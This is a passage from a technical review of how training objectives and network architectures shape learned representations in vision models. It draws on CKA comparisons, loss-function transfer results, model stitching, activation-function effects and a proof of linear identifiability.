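The length of the network's output vector also served as a warning sign that an image was unlike the training data, since such images tend to have short outputs. It worked well for heavily degraded photographs and fairly well for chest X-rays and galaxies. It missed mild blur and changes in contrast, because the augmentations had trained the network to ignore them.

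## How far back from the output does the objective's influence reach?

Results on neural collapse and the invariances of contrastive training mainly describe the layers nearest the loss. But a ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, and large vision transformers have 24 or more. Comparing networks layer by layer shows how many of these blocks the objective changes.

### Labels and SimCLR, layer by layer

Grigg and colleagues trained six ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, three with labels and three with SimCLR, each from different random weights. Each ResNet block adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum, so the team compared both the corrections and the sums, using linear CKA on the 10,000 test images.

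The running totals were similar at matching depths through most of the network, then diverged rapidly in the last three blocks. The corrections were similar only in the first few layers, where both kinds of network may detect simple patterns such as edges. Grigg and colleagues conclude that the two methods produce similar representations in different ways.

However, high similarity between running totals can hide differences. Suppose the early blocks of two networks both represent shape as ±3. A later block then adds colour as ±1 in one network and size as ±1 in the other. If the three features are independent, the CKA between the later blocks' corrections is 0, but the CKA between the running totals is 81/82, or about 0.99. The similar middle layers show that the two networks share their strongest features, but the objective may still have changed weaker ones.

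In the last three blocks, each network fitted its own objective. The CKA between a layer and the class labels rose with depth in both networks, but much faster near the end of the supervised one. Although SimCLR never used the labels, linear probes classified images more accurately from its deeper layers. Learning to ignore the augmentations evidently helped to bring images of the same class together.

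In the invariance test, the SimCLR network's representations of two altered copies of each image became more alike with depth, especially in the last few layers. In the supervised network, they became less alike until the last three blocks, where their similarity rose slightly. The test used the kind of augmentation each network had trained with, which for the supervised network was only cropping and flipping. Even these milder changes affected its representations, so it must have been some way from neural collapse on the test images.

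SimCLR's invariance was strongest in the projector, which engineers discard after training. Similarity to the class labels fell after the projector's first layer. Grigg and colleagues suggest that the projector acts as a buffer that lets earlier layers keep class information the contrastive loss doesn't need. The representation people use therefore depends partly on how many layers separate it from the loss.

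### Nine losses with the same labels

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021) varied only the loss or a penalty added to it, and kept the ResNet-50 architecture, the ImageNet photographs and the labels the same. They trained eight networks with each of the nine resulting objectives.

The networks were similar, as measured by CKA, up to about block 13 of 16, whatever loss they were trained with. In the last few layers, networks trained with the standard softmax loss were much more similar to each other than to networks trained with other losses, so different random starting weights can't explain the whole divergence. The main findings also held for Inception v3, a second convolutional architecture.

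To describe what changed in the last layer before the output, Kornblith and colleagues measured class separation:

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their representations. d_within is the average distance within a class, and d_total is the average over all pairs, with every class counted equally. If all representations have length 1 and all classes are the same size, 1 − R² is the share of the variance within classes. For the four coloured shapes with shape as the label, R² is 0.5 when shape and colour have equal weight, 0.9 when their weights are 3 and 1, and 1 when colour disappears.

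The table shows six of the nine versions. The logit penalty discourages large class scores, and the sigmoid loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. To measure transfer, the team froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last-layer representations of eight other image datasets.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation, R² | Average transfer accuracy | Accuracy on types of car |
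|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | 76% | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 74% | 54.8% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 75% | 56.1% |
| Softmax with logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 71% | 48.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 66% | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 48% | 15.3% |

The ImageNet scores differ by less than one point, but average transfer accuracy ranges from 48% to 76%. Across all nine versions, the rank correlation between class separation and transfer accuracy was −0.93. This is probably because other tasks often depend on variation within an ImageNet class. If one label covers many types of car, a network that maps them all to nearly the same point keeps little information for telling them apart.

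Another experiment varied only the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.03 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged (77.5% and 77.6%), but class separation rose from 0.475 to 0.770 and accuracy on cars fell from 51.8% to 25.7%. The trade-off is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of comparing very different loss formulas.

Greater separation sometimes helps, as it did when Kornblith and colleagues trained new linear classifiers for the original ImageNet classes on only 40,000 images. Slightly greater separation also helped a little on a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are ImageNet classes.

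Fine-tuning the whole network on the new task made the choice of loss matter much less, with average accuracy ranging only from 85.1% to 86.4% across losses. Fine-tuning mostly changes the later layers, where the losses had produced different representations.

### Why didn't the losses reach their shared optimum?

In theory, cross-entropy, label smoothing and squared error all lead to the same collapsed geometry, but only at the best possible solution, where R² would be 1. None of these networks came close to that, which may explain why their results differ from the theory. With softmax, about 65% of the variance still lay within classes. Kornblith and colleagues also chose when to stop training by accuracy on held-out images, which has no particular connection to collapse. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that different losses gave similar results after long training on CIFAR-10, which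 has only ten classes.

More training might not have closed the gap. Class separation in the softmax networks peaked early and then fell, while with the other losses it levelled off or kept rising. We can therefore infer little from the shared optimum about ImageNet networks trained for a practical length of time. In those networks, the loss formula can have a large effect on the last few layers, even when the labels stay the same.

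Class separation doesn't explain every difference between losses, either. In the comparison by Muttenthaler and colleagues, networks trained with cosine softmax matched human judgements more often than those trained with label smoothing, although cosine softmax separates the classes more strongly here. How the classes are arranged relative to one another must matter too.

### Stitching two networks together

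CKA compares the distances between representations, but it doesn't test whether later layers could use one representation in place of another. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, tested this directly. They took the early layers of network B, added a simple trainable layer s, and connected it to the later layers of network A. Only the new layer was trainable. The stitching penalty is

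penalty = lowest error of [A's later layers ∘ s ∘ B's early layers] − error of A

where ∘ means that each part receives the output of the part to its right. For convolutional networks, s applies the same linear map at every position in the image. A penalty near zero means that B's early layers can replace A's for this task.

Bansal and colleagues stitched ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with self-supervised methods, including SimCLR and DINO, to one trained with labels. The stitching penalty was at most about 5 percentage points at every layer. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, the CKA between a SimCLR network and a labelled one ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points.

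The added layer could in principle produce the low penalties by itself, so the team also tested the early layers of an untrained network. The penalty was high, particularly when these layers replaced most of the network trained on labels. The low penalties therefore depend on what the self-supervised networks had learned.

The two measures disagree because stitching isn't affected by anything that the later layers don't need. Suppose a representation has a weight of 1 for shape and 3 for colour. Its CKA with the shape-only representation is 1/√82, or 0.11. But if the task is to name the shape, the stitching layer can drop the colour and pass on the shape, so the stitching penalty is 0. Bansal and colleagues see this as an advantage, because adding a thousand random activations to a representation would lower its CKA without making it less useful. It is a drawback for testing the invariance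 version of the claim, because stitching can't show whether a network has discarded colour or kept it.

Stitching experiments support the idea that early layers depend less on the objective. Bansal and colleagues trained some networks on CIFAR-10 with only two labels, animal and object, and others with 10% or 50% of the labels replaced at random. The first half of each network could replace the first half of a normally trained one with little loss of accuracy. The swap failed only when all the labels were random.

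### When stitching finds too much similarity

Later work showed that a low penalty can be misleading. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) found that networks can be stitched together even if they rely on different cues, such as when one uses colour and the other does not. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) presents a test that accounts for such differences.

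For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until network B's early layers represent it almost exactly like the original. If B ignored colour, a blue circle could replace a red one. They then train the stitching layer on these substitutes to reproduce network A's responses to them. If A has the same invariances as B, it responds to each substitute as it does to the original, so the stitched network should also work on ordinary images. If A uses colour, its responses to the substitutes differ from its responses to the originals, and the stitched network performs badly on them.

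The team stitched four ResNet-18 networks into a network trained on CIFAR-10 with labels. The first was that same network, the second was trained the same way from new random weights, and the third was trained with SimCLR. The fourth was trained on images in which a coloured pixel indicated the class, and it did little better than chance without that pixel.

In ordinary stitching, all four networks agreed well with the labelled network in the deep layers. With the substitute images, agreement fell faster for the SimCLR network than for the retrained copy, and it quickly fell to chance for the pixel-based network. The main pattern also appeared in other architectures, including transformers. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard for this kind of similarity, so they judge the test partly by whether it gives sensible results. Still, the test resolves much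 of the disagreement. SimCLR and labelled networks contain similar class information in a form that each other's layers can use, but they differ in what they ignore.

### Larger vision models

Recent studies of larger models have mostly measured which layer works best for a given task, rather than comparing distances. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the layers of three large transformers trained with different objectives: AIMv2, which learned from captioning; DINOv2, which learned without language; and their own contrastive image-text model.

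Each model's layers near the output did well on tasks that resembled its training. On other tasks, performance often peaked in the middle layers and then fell. For example, DINOv2's middle layers were its best for answering questions about images, and AIMv2's were its best for tracking objects. The middle layers of the image-text model rivalled AIMv2 on language tasks and DINOv2 on spatial ones, although its final layer did very poorly on some of these tasks.

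In a smaller version of the image-text model, Bolya and colleagues estimate that the last six layers mainly produce the output the contrastive loss requires. That is about a quarter of the network, close to the share in which the ResNets diverged. The share also depends on the architecture. When they changed how the model combines information from patches into a single output, the best layer for detecting objects moved closer to the end.

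Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) make a more controlled comparison in *Reading Between the Layers*, using CLIP, DINO and MAE transformers that each have about a billion parameters and were trained on the same data. They trained a classifier on photographs of objects and tested it on pictures of the objects' written names, and vice versa. The classifier can succeed only if the network represents a horse and the word "horse" in similar ways.

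All three models could recognise both the objects and the words well before the output. Only CLIP represented the two similarly, and only in the last tenth of its layers. Since CLIP is the only one trained to match images with text, this is good evidence that the objective can create a specific similarity very late in the network. Training on that objective may not be the only way to create it, because a DINO model with seven billion parameters and more training data also showed some transfer between objects and words.

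Whether the final layers lose information depends on the kind of information as well as the training objective. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tested this in language and vision models.

Among the vision models, ImageNet accuracy kept rising to the last layer in DINOv2, MAE and a supervised transformer. It peaked midway through the layers of AIM, which learns by predicting an image piece by piece in a fixed order.

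Finer details show a different pattern. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) tested how well each layer matches corresponding parts of objects in different images. Supervised transformers and CLIP became much worse at this after their best layer, while DINOv3 largely kept this ability. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) found a similar contrast on several tests of recognising rotated objects. These models also differ in training data, so the objective may not be the only cause.

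Models trained with different objectives can lose some of the same detail. Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, used linear probes to predict how much of each image consists of coarse or fine patterns. The probes worked best in the middle layers of both CLIP and DINOv2, and less well towards the output.

### Are the early layers really alike?

One stitching experiment seems to suggest that they aren't. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a stitching layer to connect the early layers of DINOv2 to the later layers of SigLIP 2, and classified satellite images with the result. When they trained the stitching layer only on the labels, accuracy was 25.1% with the stitch at layer 2 of 24 and 68.6% at layer 22. Training it first to reproduce SigLIP 2's final output raised these figures to 51.7% and 71.8%.

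Early stitches can fail even when the two halves come from the same model, probably because the stitching layer is hard to train through so many frozen layers. In a control by Mai and colleagues, stitching DINOv2 to itself at layer 6 gave an accuracy of only 41.5%, compared with 59.8% for stitching it to SigLIP 2 at the same layer. They suggest that early layers may contain features specific to each model's training, but that would not explain why DINOv2 stitches poorly to itself.

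*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. It traces how strongly the layers of a transformer influence one another, and it found that CLIP, DINO and a supervised model differed in their shallow and middle layers as well as their deep ones. Similar representations can come from different computations, as with the corrections in Grigg and colleagues' ResNets.

Late layers can also differ for reasons other than the objective, such as model size or architecture. *ViT-Split* (2025) reports that DINOv2 models of different sizes are more alike in their early layers than in their late ones. In *Norm or Direction?* (2026), two image classifiers with different architectures, VMamba and MambaOut, had similar early stages but different final ones. Retraining for segmentation changed VMamba's final stage considerably and MambaOut's very little, so the architecture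 can affect how strongly a new objective changes the late layers.

The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the conflicting results about which models are alike. Shkolnikov's comparison, in which SigLIP was more similar to DINOv2 than to CLIP, mostly used layers well before the output. If the objective has less influence at that depth, sharing an objective should predict similarity less well there than near the output.

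Early layers could be similar because of the architecture or because of the training images. The ResNets that Grigg and Kornblith and their colleagues compared shared both, and almost any collection of photographs contains edges and textures. Separating the two influences requires networks with different architectures trained on the same images.

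## When does the architecture change the geometry?

In theory, the labels determine the last-layer geometry of any classifier flexible enough to reach the best possible solution. But in several experiments, changing one part of the network changed the geometry, even though the data, labels and loss stayed the same.

### Tanh and ReLU

Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, changed only the activation function, comparing tanh with ReLU. Tanh levels off at −1 and +1, whereas ReLU levels off only on the negative side. They trained networks with one hidden layer to classify inputs from four random clusters in a high-dimensional space, with two clusters per label. If the clusters are the four coloured shapes and the label is the shape, the red and blue circles share a label.

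Alleman and colleagues measured the hidden layer's CKA with the labels and with the inputs. They also trained linear probes for groupings that the network had not learned, which in the example would include colour.

The tanh and ReLU networks both learned the task, but the tanh networks' representations were more like the labels, while the ReLU networks' were more like the inputs. During training, groupings that the networks were not trained on became harder to read from the tanh networks and easier to read from the ReLU networks. The same objective therefore had opposite effects on information the task did not need, which is a serious problem for the invariance version of the claim.

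The difference comes from how each hidden unit learns. If w is the list of a unit's input weights, one training step changes it by

Δw ∝ Σᵢ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ

where f′ is the slope of the activation function and εᵢ combines the network's error on input i with the unit's output weight. For a unit that counts towards the answer "circle", ε is positive for circles and negative for squares. Suppose that at the start w·x is 2 for the red circle and −0.5 for the blue circle.

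| Activation function | Slope for the red circle | Slope for the blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| Tanh | 0.07 | 0.79 |

The ReLU unit learns only from the red circle, so its initial preference for red circles grows. The tanh unit learns mostly from the blue circle, so its two responses become more equal. This assumes that the inputs are nearly perpendicular, as random high-dimensional vectors are, so learning from one circle hardly changes the response to the other. Other ReLU units start out preferring blue circles, and the layer still represents colour.

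To test this explanation, Alleman and colleagues capped ReLU so that it levelled off at both ends. The networks then behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU so that it was linear around zero, as tanh nearly is, had only a modest effect, so the levelling off at both ends seems to be the main cause.

The contrast depends on the task. When no straight boundary could separate the two classes in the input, neither kind of network developed a hidden layer that resembled the labels. Adding enough noise to the training inputs made tanh networks switch quite suddenly to keeping the input structure, while ReLU networks changed much less.

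The same contrast appeared, though its size varied, in networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers, and in a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 trained on photographs. Rupa's experiments suggested that the activation function affects the scale of a collapsing representation, which CKA does not measure. In the networks here, it also affects the arrangement of the points.

### Directions that barely affect the output

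An architecture can also make it hard for a network to learn from some differences between inputs. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) demonstrates this with two classes that form concentric rings in one plane of a high-dimensional input space, where every other direction contains only noise. A plain fully connected network learned to separate the rings however the plane was oriented, but a ResNet-18 rarely did when the plane was chosen at random. Instead, it fitted the training data by using the noise in other directions, so it failed on new examples.

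To explain this, Movahedi and colleagues define the average geometry of an architecture as

G = average of ∇f ∇fᵀ

where f is the network's output and ∇f lists how fast it changes with each input number. At the start of training, the average runs over random weights and random inputs. For a direction u of length 1, uᵀGu is the average squared rate at which the output changes along u.

One of their examples has three input numbers, a convolution with weights a and b, and average pooling, which takes the mean of the convolution's two outputs:

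f = ½ [(a x₁ + b x₂) + (a x₂ + b x₃)] = ½ [a x₁ + (a + b) x₂ + b x₃]

Moving the input by (1, −1, 1) changes the output by ½ [a − (a + b) + b], which is 0 for any weights. This network therefore cannot learn to separate two classes that differ only in that direction, whatever the training objective. In a ResNet-18, the response in the weak directions is small but not zero.

Movahedi and colleagues prove that average pooling makes G vary with direction, but convolution alone does not. They show that G is the same in every direction for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without pooling or skip connections (which carry a layer's input past it unchanged).

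The unevenness persists because, early in training, G changes roughly in proportion to G S G, where S describes how the inputs vary in each direction. If the inputs vary equally in two directions, but G is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second, then G changes a hundred times more slowly in the second.

The labels do not appear in G S G. Movahedi and colleagues prove that, for squared error and a randomly initialised output layer, the terms containing the labels average to zero over random starts at the first training step. The average initial change therefore depends on the architecture and the inputs but not on the labels.

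They prove the formula only for the start of training in two simple kinds of wide network. They conjecture that weak directions stay weak throughout training, in other architectures too, and call this the geometric invariance hypothesis. To test it, they relabelled CIFAR-10 images according to their position along a single direction. A small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer all fitted the training images perfectly, but their accuracy on new images was lower when the labels depended on a weaker direction.

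These results describe how the output responds to the input, so they don't predict CKA between hidden layers. The effect may also matter less in practice than the rings suggest. When the team removed the weak directions from photographs of animals and objects, accuracy fell less than when they removed random directions with as much variation. Ordinary photographs seem to have relatively little useful information in the directions these architectures handle badly.

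### Transformers and convolutional networks

When transformers began to rival convolutional networks at classifying images, it was unclear whether the two had learned similar representations. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared them using CKA, mostly with classifiers trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images.

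The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer's. The rest of the ResNet's layers resembled the next third of the transformer's, and the transformer's last layers did not resemble any of the ResNet's. The transformer's layers were also much more similar to one another from bottom to top than the ResNet's were.

Attention explains part of this. Even in its lowest layers, a transformer has some attention heads that combine information from nearby patches and others that combine it from across the image. Groups of heads that combined more distant patches produced outputs that were less similar to the lower layers of the ResNet, which only combine nearby patches.

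Skip connections also affect the geometry. When Raghu and colleagues trained transformers without the skip connections in one block, the representations before that block no longer resembled those after it.

The transformer's last layers may differ because of how the classifier uses them. A standard vision transformer adds a class token, an extra list of numbers that belongs to no patch, and classifies the image from that token alone. The loss therefore has little direct effect on the final representations of the patches, which still closely matched the corresponding parts of the image. In a transformer trained on the same labels but classifying from the average of all its patches, as a ResNet does, the final patch representations kept much less information about location.

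Later comparisons disagree about how much architecture matters. Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, found that transformers formed one cluster and convolutional networks another. The transformers included classifiers, image-text models and the self-supervised DINOv2, so networks with different objectives were more alike than networks with different architectures. This contradicts the agreement version of the claim, but the study's only convolutional networks were two sizes of ResNet, and it did not match the training data across networks. Ciernik and colleagues saw no obvious clusters by architecture among their 64 models.

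*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) controls the objective and the data better, with 64 classifiers all trained on ImageNet-1k. It tests universality, the extent to which a network's representations recur in other networks, and finds no significant difference between types of architecture. However, the 95% confidence interval for the share of variation explained by architecture runs from 0 to 29%. Two types of network could also be equally universal and still have different representations.

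For models that analyse microscope images of tissue, *MOSAIC* (2026) reports that geometry varies more consistently with the training objective than with the type of architecture. The objective had a positive effect in all six groups of models and on all seven similarity measures. In one data collection, though, the only purely convolutional model was also the only supervised one, so the effects of architecture and objective are hard to separate there.

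The layer at which a representation becomes useful can also depend on the architecture. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) compares network layers with a representation of which objects tend to occur together. A transformer matched it well by layers 6 to 8, while a ResNet matched it equally well only in deeper layers. Comparing the two networks at the same relative depth could therefore make them look less alike than they are.

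### World models with different encoders

A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to predict the same environments makes world models more alike. Each model had a frozen image encoder (DINOv2, SigLIP, MAE or a ResNet-18) and a trainable predictor, a six-layer transformer with the same design in every model. The five simulated environments included mazes, a rope and a pile of grains.

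Over ten passes through the training data, the predictors with SigLIP and MAE became more similar to a reference predictor with DINOv2 in most environments, as measured by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. The predictor with the ResNet stayed the least similar.

The prediction task itself seems to have made the predictors more similar, beyond any similarity they inherited from their encoders. After one pass, the predictors usually overlapped less with each other than their encoders did, but their overlap often rose by the tenth pass. The predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders during that time.

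Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the difference between convolutional networks and transformers. The gap persisted after about 50 passes and did not depend on using DINOv2 as the reference. Poor performance can't fully explain it either, because in one of the mazes the model with the ResNet planned successfully 76% of the time, slightly more often than the models with the three larger versions of DINOv2.

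But the encoders also differ in their training and output format, and only one is convolutional. Their objectives are not quite the same either, because the predictors share a loss formula but each predicts the future output of its own encoder. The comparison is good evidence that similar prediction tasks can make models more alike, but much weaker evidence that architecture limits how far they converge.

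Li and colleagues also stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. In the maze above, a model that began with DINOv2's layers and ended with SigLIP's succeeded 90% of the time. In another maze, models that began with MAE's layers succeeded at most 2% of the time. Similar neighbourhoods therefore don't guarantee that one model's layers can replace another's.

### Two architectures and two training tasks

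In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026) varied both the architecture and the training task. They used data from two time projection chambers (TPCs), detectors that record the paths of charged particles as points in three dimensions. They compared a ResNet adapted to such data with a much smaller network based on PointNet, which processes each point separately and then keeps the largest value of each feature across all points. Both networks represent an event as 512 numbers.

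The team trained each network on a simple two-class task, froze it, and then trained linear probes on it for other tasks. They also trained probes on untrained networks. The table gives the probes' accuracy when the network was trained on data from the same detector.

| Task for the probe | Always guessing the commonest class | ResNet, untrained | ResNet, trained | PointNet, untrained | PointNet, trained |
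|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of decay, magnesium-20 | 54.3% | 91.1% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Three kinds of decay, magnesium-21 | 56.3% | 85.2% | 95.1% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Number of tracks, oxygen-16 | 48.2% | 60.1% | 70.1% | 80.1% | 83.5% |
| Three or four tracks, boron-10 | 51.7% | 52.1% | 62.7% | 87.2% | 89.9% |

The untrained PointNet beat the trained ResNet on every task, although the ResNet had about 250 times as many parameters. PointNet's design probably suits these tasks. The physicists defined the kinds of decay by a particle's energy and how far it travelled, and PointNet takes the largest value over all points, which is a natural way to measure the extent of a track.

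Switching the training task changed a trained network's probe accuracy by at most about 7 percentage points, while switching between the two architectures changed it by up to 27 points. One task was to tell protons from alpha particles in the first detector, and the other was to tell events with few tracks from events with many in the second.

Wheeler and colleagues report that the untrained architecture contributed more than training did in all 16 of their comparisons with linear probes. That count uses a score averaged over classes, on which always guessing the same class scores very low. When measured by accuracy, the untrained architecture contributed more in 14 of the 16. Both exceptions involve the ResNet on the boron task, where the untrained network was barely better than guessing.

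This is the clearest case here of architecture mattering more than the training task, but it concerns what a linear probe can decode. The study did not measure how similar the representations were. Plots of their main directions of variation showed that the two architectures arranged the same events differently, even when linear probes on the two were about equally accurate.

### Conditions under which architecture matters

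A training objective rarely determines every property of a representation. Architecture can affect the properties the objective leaves undetermined, and can prevent a network from reaching the geometry the objective favours. These two effects suggest several conditions under which architecture should matter most.

The effect should be largest when training hardly changes the network's features. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, analyse a very wide layer with random weights w and biases b. The dot product between its representations of inputs x and y is

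k(x, y) = average of φ(w·x + b) φ(w·y + b)

where φ is the activation function. Labels and losses don't appear in this formula. In what researchers call the lazy regime, a network learns its task while its weights hardly move, and the same formula still describes the representation after training. A network trained on shape and one trained on colour would then have identical geometries. When the features do change, the objective leaves its mark. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found that training classifiers stretched the representation near the boundaries between classes.

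Longer training sometimes weakens the architecture's influence. When Movahedi and colleagues used more data and more training steps, their ResNet-18 began to fit random labels on inputs that varied mainly in its weak directions. When they kept the number of steps fixed, it struggled to fit the labels again. But networks still did better on new inputs when the labels depended on strong directions, even with high learning rates that move the weights further from their starting point.

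Architecture should also matter more when the dataset is small, because a flexible network has less data from which to learn the structure that another network has built in. Convolutional networks, for example, combine nearby parts of an image by design. Raghu and colleagues found that large transformers learned to do this in their lowest layers when trained on the larger JFT-300M dataset, but not when trained only on ImageNet. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) reports that the match between transformer and ResNet layers changes considerably with small training sets, and that the transformer can then need more layers than the ResNet to reach a similar representation. More data does not remove every difference, since the last layers in Raghu and colleagues' comparison differed even after training on JFT-300M.

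Limited capacity has a similar effect. In Alleman and colleagues' experiments, networks with one hidden layer did not represent the labels clearly when a straight boundary could not separate the classes. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, narrow networks collapsed less on random labels. The success of the tiny PointNet shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to this kind of capacity.

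Evidence is mixed on whether architecture matters most in the early layers, which are furthest from the loss. In Alleman and colleagues' deep networks, the representation resembled the inputs less and the labels more with each layer, but tanh and ReLU networks still differed in the last layer. Raghu and colleagues found that the transformer's early layers resembled ResNet layers at different depths, while its last layers had no counterpart in the ResNet.

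Built-in symmetries have the most predictable effect, because the architecture guarantees an invariance that a training objective could at best encourage. PointNet combines points by taking the largest value of each feature, which doesn't depend on the order of the points, so no training objective can make its output represent that order. Similarly, no choice of weights lets the three-number convolution detect a change of (1, −1, 1).

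Finally, architecture can determine which solution a network learns when several fit the training data equally well. The two architectures in Hermann and Lampinen's study favoured the same features, but Movahedi and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They built a task in which either of two features, position along a line or distance from the centre of a ring, predicted the label. When the line lay in a direction the network responded to strongly, the network used the line and ignored the ring. As they moved the line into directions that produced weaker responses, the network relied increasingly on the ring, even though the ring needs a more complex boundary.

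## Why can different networks trained on one objective agree up to a linear map?

Changing a network's architecture can change the distances between its representations even when the task stays the same, as it did with tanh and ReLU, but the two networks' representations may still be related in a simple way. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two networks of a common type give the same output probabilities, one fixed matrix turns the last-layer representations of the first into those of the second. Multiplying by a matrix can rotate, stretch or skew a set of points, but it keeps straight lines straight.

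The theorem covers networks whose output probabilities have the form

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summed over all possible outputs y′

where f(x) is the representation of input x and g(y) is a list of equally many numbers for output y. In an image classifier, g(y) is the list of weights for class y. In a contrastive model, y is a candidate partner for x, and g(y) is a network's output for that candidate. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the text so far, y is the next token (a word or part of one), and g(y) is a list of weights for that token.

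With unlimited data, the cross-entropy training objective is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true probability of each output given the input. Any two networks that reach this optimum therefore assign the same probabilities.

### The proof

Let f and g belong to one network, and f′ and g′ to another with the same probabilities. For any two outputs a and b, dividing the probability of a by that of b cancels the sum in the denominator:

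p(a|x) / p(b|x) = exp( f(x)·[g(a) − g(b)] )

This ratio is the same in both networks, so taking logarithms gives

f′(x)·[g′(a) − g′(b)] = f(x)·[g(a) − g(b)]

That is one equation about f′(x). If a representation has M numbers, we need M such equations, from M pairs of outputs. Let the M differences g(a) − g(b) be the columns of a matrix L, and build L′ from the other network in the same way. The equations become

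L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x)

If both matrices have inverses, then

f′(x) = A f(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ

The linear map A depends only on the output vectors, so it is the same for every input. The proof doesn't involve layers, connections or activation functions, so one network could be recurrent and the other a transformer, provided that they have the same outputs and representations of the same length.

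### Why there must be enough outputs

L is invertible only if its M columns are linearly independent, which requires at least M + 1 outputs. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition.

Suppose a network's last layer has two units, but the only labels are "circle" and "square", with output vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The second unit has no effect on the probabilities, so it can take any value.

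| Image | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Red square | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Blue circle | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Blue square | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Both networks give the same probabilities for every image. The first network encodes colour in its second unit. The second network places the red images at two opposite corners of a square and the blue images at the other two, so no straight line separates the colours. A linear probe could therefore decode colour from the first network but not from the second, and no matrix turns one representation into the other.

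In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) extend the theorem to such cases and to networks with representations of different lengths. They prove that the linear relationship still holds for the part of each representation that affects the outputs, while the rest can differ arbitrarily.

GPT-2 has more than enough outputs, with about 50,000 tokens and, in its smallest version, representations of 768 numbers. An ImageNet transformer with 1,000 classes and representations of 768 numbers also has enough, but a ResNet-50, whose representations have 2,048 numbers, does not. The width of the last layer is therefore one architectural choice that matters here. Zhu and colleagues' proof of neural collapse requires at least as many units as classes, so no classifier meets the conditions of both theorems.

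### What the matrix can change

Suppose two networks must name both the shape and colour of each of the four images, which gives four labels. The variable s is the shape (1 for a circle, −1 for a square), and c is the colour (1 for red, −1 for blue).

| | Representation of an image | Output vector of a label |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | (3s, c/3) | (s/3, 3c) |
| Network 2 | (s/3, 3c) | (3s, c/3) |

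In both networks, the dot product is 2 for the correct label, 0 for a label that is right about only the shape or only the colour, and −2 for one that is wrong about both. Both therefore give the correct label a probability of 78%. The matrix that turns the first representation into the second is

A = [1/9, 0; 0, 9]

with a semicolon between its rows. It divides the shape coordinate by 9 and multiplies the colour coordinate by 9.

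In Network 1, the red circle is 0.67 from the blue circle and 6 from the red square, so the images cluster by shape. In Network 2, these distances are reversed, and the images cluster by colour. Measured from the centre, the angle between the red circle and the red square is 167° in Network 1 and 13° in Network 2. The linear CKA between the two networks is only 0.02, even though their outputs are identical. Canonical correlation analysis, which is unaffected by invertible linear maps, gives a perfect score of 1.

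If a linear probe can read a feature from one network, another linear probe can read it from the other. If w is the vector of probe weights for Network 1, the weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw give the same answers in Network 2. Parallel directions also stay parallel, so if the step from square to circle is the same for red and blue images in one network, it is the same in the other. But a probe for colour needs a weight of 3 in Network 1 and only 1/3 in Network 2. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights, or on a few noisy examples, might therefore find colour only in Network 2.

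Other parts of the objective can narrow the choice of A. Weight decay would discourage both of these networks, because the squared entries of their representations and output vectors add up to 73, compared with 16 for a network that uses (s, c) for both. The penalties in the unconstrained features model favour balanced solutions for the same reason. In SimCLR, a single network produces both f and g, so A must preserve dot products and can only rotate or reflect the points. Two SimCLR networks with identical probabilities would have the same distances between points and a CKA of 1, though only at the output of the projector.

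### When the probabilities only nearly match

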